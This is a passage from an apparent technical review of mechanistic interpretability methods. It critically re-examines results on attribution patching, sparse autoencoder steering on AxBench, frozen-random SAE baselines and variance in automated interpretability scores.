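Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, changed only the scoring rule. They added the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the way from $a$ to $a'$. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, the estimate becomes

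$$(a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a' - a)^\top H\,(a' - a)$$

They can also divide the change into several steps and apply the correction at each one. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
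|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Llama-3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

The last two methods need the same number of backward passes. Zhang and Wang found that their correction tied with integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and beat it on two. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from evaluating the gradient at several points, which integrated gradients already does. They left integrated gradients out for Llama because they estimated it would take 25 GPU-days per task, although by their own count the five-step correction needs as many backward passes.

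Zhang and Wang's "true effects" are the results of exact patching, one component at a time. On a year-comparison task in GPT-2 Small, the correction raised attribution patching's overlap with exact patching's top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. Zhang and Wang also report better circuit faithfulness on the benchmark's metrics. But the correction has no terms for two components changing together, so it misses redundant components, as exact patching does.

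### Learned features against raw neurons

The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can find the units inside a model that represent a particular variable. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If researchers replace only the carry units' values with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

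Mueller and colleagues used the same kind of learned mask to select either raw neurons or SAE features, so their comparison is close to an ablation of the unit. The main text reports percentage scores for both in 16 combinations of task, model and variable. Averaged over layers, neurons scored higher in all 16, by 6.9 points on average. At each method's best layer, neurons scored 6.5 points higher on average, but SAE features scored one point higher in three combinations.

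Distributed alignment search, which learns directions for the variable in question, scored 7.1 points higher than neurons, averaged over layers. Principal components, which are directions found without reference to the variable, scored 7.1 points lower than neurons. Changing the directions alone is therefore not enough to raise the score, and the supervision probably accounts for the gain.

Something other than poor features could explain the SAE result. An SAE reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, and the swaps left the reconstruction error from the original input in place. If part of the variable's information is in that error, no choice of features can transfer it, but a mask over neurons can. The mask also had to choose among far more SAE features than neurons, with only about 100 training questions for MCQA. Letting the mask swap the error as one extra unit would show how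 much of the gap comes from the missing information.

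## Feature selection in the AxBench test of sparse autoencoders

The comparison of raw neurons with SAE features changed little besides the unit. The best-known test of SAE features for steering has no such control. Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that its text moves towards a concept. With an SAE, researchers usually take the direction $v_f$ of one feature $f$ and add it to the activation $x$ at one layer:

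$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

Here $m_f$ is a scaling factor, such as the feature's maximum activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. If $\alpha$ is too low, the text hardly changes, and if it is too high, the model repeats itself.

### One feature for each concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compares SAEs with several other steering methods. On Gemma-2-9B, it tests 500 concepts at each of two layers. The model answers ordinary instructions while a method steers it towards a concept. Another language model then gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The score is their harmonic mean, so an answer with a 0 on any of them scores 0.

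| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.186 | 0.143 |

LoReFT and LoRA train a small number of extra parameters on examples of the concept, and ReFT-r1 learns a direction from labelled examples. The SAE did worse than even DiffMean, which involves no training and only subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

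AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatically written labels for SAE features, and steered towards each concept with the feature that had that label. Its SAE entry therefore combines the learned directions, the labels, and a rule for choosing one feature per concept. That rule is a form of unit selection, like RectGrad's percentile in image methods.

The labels mostly describe the texts that activate a feature, which may differ from the text the feature produces. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a feature that responds to words about cats but promotes "cute" and "lovely". The input and output meanings differed for 70.7% of the features for which they could describe both reliably. A low AxBench score could thus mean that a feature's direction is useless for steering, or that it steers well towards something other than its label.

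SAE-A is a clean ablation because it keeps the same SAE and concepts and changes only the selection rule. It picks the feature whose activations best separate labelled examples with and without the concept. At layer 20, this raised the score for detecting the concept from 0.631 to 0.924, where guessing scores 0.5, but steering did not improve. This rules out the new selection rule as a way to improve steering, though a rule based on a feature's effects might still work.

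### The output score

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed such a rule. Their output score measures whether a feature promotes the words that its direction points to:

1. Multiply the feature's direction by the model's output weights, after the usual normalisation, and list the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest results.
2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly.
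3. Find the listed token that now ranks highest among the predictions for the next token. Call its rank $r$ and its probability $p$.
4. Compute $P = (1 - r/|V|)\,p$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.
5. Subtract the value of $P$ without amplification. On a neutral prompt this is close to zero, so one run of the model is enough.

In practice, the rank hardly affects the output score, which is essentially the probability of the most likely token on the list. A token with a probability of at least 0.01 cannot rank below 100th, and Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996 for such a token.

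Two of their examples show the difference the output score can detect. A feature at layer 8 whose list consists of forms of "primary" has an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it produces "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 whose list consists of forms of "hair" scores 0.808, and steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

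In a first test on randomly chosen features, Arad and colleagues counted how often the 20 tokens listed for a feature appeared in steered text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. This test is partly circular because the filter and the count use the same tokens. AxBench is a better test because its judge checks for the concept itself.

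### How much of the gain came from filtering

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE entry on Gemma-2-9B, first with all features and then with four minimum output scores from 0.0001 to 0.1. The highest minimum gave the best result at both layers:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun with the best filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
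| Gain from rerunning | 0.102 | 0.247 |
| Gain from filtering | 0.253 | 0.083 |

Filtering accounts for 71% of the total gain at layer 20 but only 25% at layer 31. The abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement after filtering, which is roughly right relative to the published AxBench score. Filtering multiplied the score from the paper's own unfiltered rerun by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

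They offer two explanations for the gap between AxBench and the unfiltered rerun. AxBench did not release its instructions, so they had to sample their own, and a language model's ratings can be unstable. Their appendix also shows that they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, and took most instructions from collections other than Alpaca-Eval, the one AxBench used for steering. They also appear to have chosen the steering strength by counting listed tokens and measuring fluency, without using the judge.

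The order of averaging may matter too. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes AxBench as combining the three ratings for each answer and then averaging over answers. Arad and colleagues average each rating over five answers and then combine the averages. Suppose there are two fluent answers, one that contains the concept but ignores the instruction and one that follows the instruction but lacks the concept. Each scores 0 under AxBench's method, so the average is 0. Under Arad and colleagues' method, the average ratings are 1 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 1 for the instruction, and the combined score is 1.2. Combining the averages never gives a lower score, and it raises the score most when steering is erratic.

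Other reruns also provide evidence that something in this setup raised the scores. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features, using the features' Neuronpedia labels, and got results largely consistent with AxBench's. Liu and colleagues used the official AxBench code and found no benefit from the output-score filter on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. They list the choice of steering strength, the instructions, the judge and model size as possible reasons for the disagreement.

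### Which concepts survive the filter

Each concept in this test has only one feature, so if that feature fails the filter, the concept drops out of the average. The filter therefore changes which concepts are counted as well as which features are used for steering. Arad and colleagues took the rival methods' scores from AxBench, and those scores cover the full list of concepts.

An invented example with ten concepts shows how much this could matter:

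| | Four easy concepts | Six hard concepts | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Rival method | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Keeping only the easy concepts doubles the SAE's score from 0.30 to 0.60 without improving any of its answers. The SAE then seems to reach 97% of the rival method's published score, but it reaches only 75% of the rival's score when both are tested on the remaining concepts.

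Nobody has scored the rival methods on the concepts that the real filter keeps, so it is unknown whether the filter removes harder ones. It seems likely, because the filter favours features tied to a few concrete words, such as "hair", and those concepts are probably easier for any method to work into a text. The random subsets in the earlier test don't answer this question because they control for the number of features but not for the difficulty of their concepts.

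The number of concepts left after filtering is also unknown. At layer 20, the scores for the four filters, from weakest to strictest, were 0.325, 0.373, 0.338 and 0.546. Most of the gain came at the last step, where the fewest concepts remain. Arad and colleagues found that middle layers tend to have low output scores, and layer 20 is close to the middle of the model's 42 layers, so the 0.546 may come from a small sample.

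The paper also states that the filtered SAE reaches 90.7% of the performance of the best representation-based method at layer 20. That percentage matches the filtered SAE's score of 0.546 divided by LoRA's 0.602. But the best method in that group is ReFT-r1, at 0.630, which makes the figure 86.7%. At layer 31, the filtered SAE beats ReFT-r1 by 0.470 to 0.401. This 0.069 lead is much smaller than the 0.247 that the SAE gained from rerunning alone, and nobody reran ReFT-r1 under the same conditions.

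Two other studies found that filtering can raise scores in this way. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a quality threshold on AxBench cut 50 concepts to 11 and finally to none as it became stricter. At one step, the apparent gain of a method based on principal components rose by about a quarter, only because concepts the method handled poorly had dropped out. That comparison at least used the concepts that survived for every method.

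*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a small SAE on steering vectors, then filters out candidates that steer inconsistently. An ablation kept the filter but replaced the SAE with randomly chosen steering vectors. At least one of these vectors passed the filter in seven cases, and in five of those the vectors that passed still beat DiffMean. The SAE beat random choice in six of the seven, so it contributed something, but part of its score came from the filter.

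### The same SAE with different selection rules

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, came closer to crossing the two components. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five architectures and six levels of sparsity on each of three models, and steered with each SAE under three selection conditions. Their own rule compares the model's confidence before and after amplifying a feature. Confidence here is the negative average log-probability of the $k$ most likely next tokens, and the rule favours features that change it most in either direction. These are the average steering scores:

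| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both selection rules did better than no selection for all five architectures on all three models, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on one kind of SAE. This result conflicts with the null result from the official AxBench code on Gemma-2-2B, though the SAEs were different.

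According to the abstract, the new rule improves on the output score by 52.52%, but the averages in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or 30% on average. The larger figure seems to be the difference between two other percentages. Compared with no selection, selecting features by the new rule raises scores by an average of 128%, and selecting them by the output score raises scores by 75%, a difference of about 53 percentage points.

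Changing either the architecture or the selection rule still changes the concepts tested as well. Each SAE had its own list of 100 concepts, drawn from its own features, and the two rules kept the same number of features but not the same ones. Wang and colleagues also sorted features into tiers by the change in confidence, scored each tier on steering, and kept the best tier for each SAE. This inflates the result unless they chose the tier on separate data.

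They also report that the link between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering disappears after selection, with the rank correlation falling from 0.298 to −0.069. But the second figure correlates interpretability with the percentage gain in steering score from selection, not with the score after selection, so the two correlations measure different things. An SAE that starts with a higher score needs a larger absolute gain to reach the same percentage.

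Jørgensen and Hansen changed both the labels and the selection. They matched features to users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches that also passed the output-score filter. SAE steering then came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several of the sites. Removing the filter lowered the score only slightly, so the output score was not the main source of the gain.

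Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts had become easier. Jørgensen and Hansen compared prompting and SAE steering on the concept rating alone and found that most of the gap had closed. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with published scores, because both methods used the same labels. Their selected features also beat random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. This separates the effect of selection from that of relabelling, but the selected and random features still represented different concepts.

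Researchers can avoid changing the concepts by steering towards a fixed goal with many features at once. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) did this in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* for three tasks, including making text less toxic and changing its sentiment. They kept each model's SAE fixed and compared four statistical rules for ranking features. They then replaced some of the selected features with neighbours, whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked features.

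On the sentiment task with Llama-2-7B, the four rules had success rates of 45.1% to 65.6%, while adding neighbours raised these rates by only 1.9 points on average. SpARE, the best rule in that setting, was the worst of the four on Gemma-2-2B. The choice of rule can therefore matter a great deal, but its effect depends on the model and SAE.

An ablation on the toxicity task with Gemma-2-2B isolates the effect of similarity. Filling the places with neighbours gave success rates 2.0 to 6.1 points higher than filling them with random features from the same pool. The ablation's baselines differ from the paper's main results for the same task (for one rule, 68.57% in the ablation and 73.77% in the main results), so the differences within the ablation are more reliable than its absolute scores.

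### Crossing representation and selection rule

A full crossing would run every selection rule on every representation and score all the combinations on the same concepts. None of these studies does so. It would need:

- a list of concepts that does not come from the labels of any SAE under test
- several representations, such as trained SAEs, raw neurons and random directions, with many candidates per concept
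- several rules, including random choice, label matching, activation and output score, each of which must choose a candidate for every concept
- the same instructions, judge, order of averaging and search for the steering strength in every cell
- new runs of the supervised methods and prompting under these conditions

The third requirement is the most important. If a rule may reject concepts, the crossing should count the unsteered model's score for any concept it rejects. The output score would also need an extra step, because its formula doesn't include the concept. One could first collect the features whose listed tokens fit the concept and then take the one with the highest output score.

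A shared list of concepts may omit some that an unsupervised method represents well. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes a partial solution, which is to give each unsupervised method its own list of concepts and train DiffMean, a supervised method, on each list. DiffMean's performance then shows how difficult each list is.

Expense is not a serious obstacle. Arad and colleagues paid $65 to judge the answers in the rerun, so judging a dozen combinations of the same size would cost less than $1,000. Computing an output score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics card, so scoring all the features in an SAE with 16,000 would take about 27 hours. Generating the steered texts would add to the expense, but the rerun already did that for 1,000 features at 14 steering strengths.

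## Sparse autoencoders with parts frozen at random values

Such a crossing should include random directions because we can't tell from a trained SAE's score alone how much of it came from training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of an SAE at random values, trained the rest, and found that the result often scored nearly as well as a fully trained SAE.

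### How an SAE is built

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into $m$ feature activations $z_j$, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds $x$ by adding up one direction $d_j$ per feature:

$$z = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Row $j$ of $W^{\text{enc}}$ determines when feature $j$ is active, and column $j$ of $W^{\text{dec}}$, which is $d_j$, determines what it contributes. The standard training loss is

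$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises large activations, which pushes most of them to zero. In the oldest design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU and sparsity comes from this penalty. Later designs change the sparsity rule:

- JumpReLU zeroes an activation unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.
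- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations in a whole batch, so $k$ is only an average per input.
- Matryoshka SAEs add a requirement that nested subsets of the features reconstruct $x$ on their own.

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always predicting the average activation. The loss does not measure whether the model itself uses the features.

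### Three partly random SAEs

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the test of randomising a classifier's weights to see whether its heatmaps change, which Khakzar and colleagues later applied to propagation rules. Korznikov and colleagues randomised the explanation method instead, in three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
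- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They trained each variant on 500 million tokens of web text, at five sparsity levels from 80 to 320 active features per token. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 features, 32 times the activation's dimension. They repeated the comparison at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B.

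Besides explained variance, they used three tests. Automated interpretability measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts which texts activate it. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from one feature or five. Causal editing trains a mask that swaps feature values between, say, Paris and Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features:

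| Variant | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, directions resembling activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

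The paper's headline figures come from two different variants, and no single variant comes close to full training on all four metrics. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.79 on explained variance, against 0.85 for full training, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. Its interpretability score is 0.87 against 0.90 in the abstract (the main text gives 0.88). The probing result, 0.69 against 0.72, comes from the fully frozen decoder, which explains only 57% of the variance and scores 0.55 on causal editing.

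That frozen decoder also contains some information about real activations, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance. With uniform random directions instead, explained variance falls from 0.57 to 0.43 and the probing score from 0.69 to 0.67.

The near-tie on probing depends on using a single feature. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran such tests on a public SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. He estimated that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.035 with one feature or 0.012 with five. The one-feature gap of 0.03 is therefore too small to interpret. With five features, the frozen decoder scores 0.05 lower than full training, and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.13 lower than full training.

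### A floor for causal editing

The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores about 0.5.

One of the Llama SAEs, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder, explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527, the soft-frozen decoder 0.521 and the frozen encoder 0.498. A frozen decoder with uniform random directions, which did explain some variance, also scored 0.485. That is 92% of the fully trained SAE's score, but no higher than the score of the SAE that explained none of the variance.

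The scores at layer 12 of Gemma cover a wider range, so the comparison there is more informative. The frozen decoders keep about a quarter of the fully trained SAE's advantage over a score of 0.5, the frozen encoder keeps nearly two thirds, and the soft-frozen decoder keeps all of it. The strongest evidence that random directions suffice for editing therefore comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions could move during training.

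### What a cosine limit of 0.8 allows

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. If $r$ is a feature's random starting direction and $f$ is a useful direction at right angles to it, the decoder may learn

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction has a cosine of 0.6 with $f$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the closest to $f$ of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with it. The limit therefore still allows a lot of learning.

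Several features together can approximate $f$ better than one can. If ten of them tilt towards $f$ and are active at once, their random parts mostly cancel, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with $f$. This would use ten of the 160 active features, which may be one reason the soft-frozen decoder reconstructs slightly less well.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that when a sparse autoencoder's feature directions must stay close to their random starting values, its success cannot come from learning meaningful directions. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary direction lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out a single feature aligning closely with a given target, but not partial alignment or combinations of features.

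A frozen decoder has a limit of 1 and a fully trained one has no limit, so the table also shows the effect of loosening the limit. With uniform random starts, explained variance rises from 0.430 at a limit of 1 to 0.785 at 0.8 and 0.852 without a limit. Training the decoder's directions within the 0.8 limit therefore achieves 84% of the gain in explained variance that comes from training them freely, and all of the gain in editing. Probing improves only without a limit, with the five-feature score dropping from 0.768 to 0.723 at 0.8 and then rising to 0.849 when the limit is removed.

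Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 after observing an ordinary JumpReLU SAE during training. After 5% of the steps, most directions were still close to their random starts, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end of training. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore more like an SAE early in training than an untrained one. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) also suggests that good reconstruction arrives well before the directions settle. In SAEs trained with limited compute, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between decoders from different random seeds was within 1.5% of the value expected by chance.

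### Freezing both parts

Each variant leaves at least one part free to learn, and that part may compensate for the frozen one. For example, an encoder can learn to work with whatever directions it gets. Randomising both parts together would test for this, but Korznikov and colleagues did so only for CLIP, an image model, and judged the features by eye.

Chanin ran the missing test on a JumpReLU SAE from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one version he shuffled the decoder's directions among the features and left the encoder intact. In another he randomised all the weights and tuned the activation threshold so that about as many features were active as before. He did not retrain either version:

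| Score | Trained SAE | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger test suite | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder has no effect on probing or interpretability, two of the four headline results, because those tests use only the encoder's output. When an SAE with a frozen decoder nearly matches a fully trained one on either test, the test is therefore measuring a trained encoder. Freezing the decoder can affect these scores only by changing what the encoder learns.

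Editing does depend on the decoder. Shuffling the decoder without retraining reduces the score to 0.290, well below that of an edit that does nothing, probably because the wrong directions disrupt the model's other answers. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen random decoders, each paired with a trained encoder, scored 0.55 to 0.56 at the same layer. The two studies used different SAEs, but a gap this large suggests that the encoder adapts to its decoder. The mask in the editing test is also trained, so it could compensate for poor features too.

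Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen SAEs' probing scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of its many thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance. Chanin's random SAE scores 0.744, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its margin over guessing is about two thirds of the trained SAE's, and the remaining third requires training.

Neither study has a full factorial design. Korznikov and colleagues did not test an SAE with both parts random, and Chanin did not test a random encoder with a trained decoder. Their results can't be combined into one design because the SAEs differ and only Korznikov and colleagues trained the remaining part with the frozen one in place.

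### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, JumpReLU recovered 7% of the features and BatchTopK 9%, although both explained 71% of the variance. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. Matryoshka did about as badly, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features and each of the others recovered at most three.

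The abstract reports the 9% as a result about SAEs in general, but that figure depends heavily on the sparsity rule. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in whether the limit on active features applies to each input or to the whole batch. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success as an artefact of the artificial data, because a TopK SAE with frozen parts does about as well as a fully trained one on real activations. That argument relies on the same tests that, according to the paper, cannot show whether an SAE has learned the right features.

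They also tried the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a more structured artificial benchmark. Recovery here is the average, over true features, of the highest cosine with any learned direction:

| Sparsity rule | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
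| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Korznikov and colleagues cite these results as further evidence that an SAE can have good reconstruction but poor recovery. The absolute values support this, since BatchTopK explains 89% of the variance but has a recovery of only 0.489. But the two measures rank the eight SAEs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so on this benchmark explained variance is still a good guide to which of two SAEs has better recovery.

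### SAEs trained on random language models

An earlier study, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. It used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). In many settings, especially in the larger models, the SAEs' interpretability and reconstruction scores were close to those for the trained model. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, interpretability fell almost to chance.

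The control suggests that SAEs can find easily described features in a random network because the network still receives a consistent vector for each token, which allows features that respond to one word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not increase. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because it measures how predictable a feature is, regardless of its complexity.

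Korznikov and colleagues report some abstract features in frozen SAEs, such as one for words expressing kindness, but they found these by looking through the highest-scoring examples. Comparing the spread over tokens in frozen and fully trained SAEs would also show whether their similar interpretability scores come from equally abstract features.

### Little learned or little measured

The summary posted online with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that SAEs are "barely better than random baselines" and that current metrics are too weak to detect real features. The second conclusion undermines the first, because if a test cannot detect what training adds, a near-tie on that test is not evidence that training adds little. The paper itself makes a more careful claim, presenting its baselines as a check on evaluation rather than a judgement of SAEs.

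The case against the metrics is stronger. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin found that probing accuracy with 16 features exceeded 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while the SAEs' average cosine similarity with the matching true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so an SAE could improve considerably without raising its probing score. The metrics are also poor at detecting the effects of the small design changes that researchers usually compare. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably detected a difference between the variants.

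The evidence gives less support to the claim that training adds little. Randomising all the weights lowered every score that Chanin tested, and scores for probing, interpretability and causal editing rose steadily while four other SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Korznikov and colleagues establish the narrower claim that an SAE can get good scores without freely learning both its encoder and its decoder.

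They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three frozen variants alongside it and report the gap on each metric. Adding a fourth variant with both parts frozen would take almost no extra work, since it needs only a threshold. It would also give each metric a floor, so readers could compare a gap of 0.03 with the full difference between a random SAE and a trained one, which was only 0.096 for interpretability in Chanin's test.

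## Pipeline choices in automated interpretability scores

Automated interpretability scores come from a pipeline in which one language model describes a feature and another tests the description. If a random SAE and a trained one differ by only about 0.1 in this score, small choices in the pipeline could shift the score by more than the differences researchers want to measure.

### From examples to a score

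Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and most of the descriptions scored poorly, as OpenAI reported. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAE features:

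1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature activates.
2. Show the explaining model 40 short passages with the activating words marked, and ask for a brief description.
3. Give the description to a scoring model and test whether it predicts the feature's behaviour on other passages.

There are several ways to do the last step. For simulation, the scoring model predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat a$ and the true activations $a$:

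$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar a)(\hat a - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum(\hat a - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Detection tests only predictions of whether the feature activates anywhere in a passage. Fuzzing marks some words in each passage, sometimes the wrong ones, and tests judgments of whether the marked words fit the description. On both, guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

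Purity comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, from 0 to 2, and the test discards the doubtful passages rated 1. It then ranks the rest by the feature's activation and computes the average precision:

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the share of all passages containing the concept that rank in the top $j$, and $p_j$ is the share of the top $j$ passages that contain the concept. If only the first and third of four ranked passages contain the concept, purity is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or about 0.83.

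These scores can disagree. Across 800 descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing scores, but only 0.44 between simulation and detection scores. Some errors are also hard to find. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but randomly chosen passages would seldom expose the mistake because they rarely contain "stop".

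### Five factors and their shares

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the four scores depend on the pipeline. They used Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with Gemini Flash for all the scoring. They aimed for 250 features per condition and got between 100 and 267.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Text corpus | The Pile (on which the SAEs were trained), C4, Wikipedia, GitHub code |
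| Draw of examples | Five random sets of ten from each feature's 100 most strongly activating passages |
| Explaining model | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | The original description and three paraphrases |
| SAE architecture | ReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka |

They then used variance decomposition, which treats each score as an overall average plus a separate contribution from each factor:

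$$s = \mu + \alpha_{\text{feature}} + \beta_{\text{corpus}} + \gamma_{\text{draw}} + \delta_{\text{explainer}} + \epsilon_{\text{architecture}}, \qquad \rho_f = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}$$

If scores change a lot when a factor changes, its contributions have a large variance $\sigma_f^2$, and it gets a large share $\rho_f$. The printed formula has no term for paraphrases, but the results include one. These are the shares in per cent:

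| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explaining model | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
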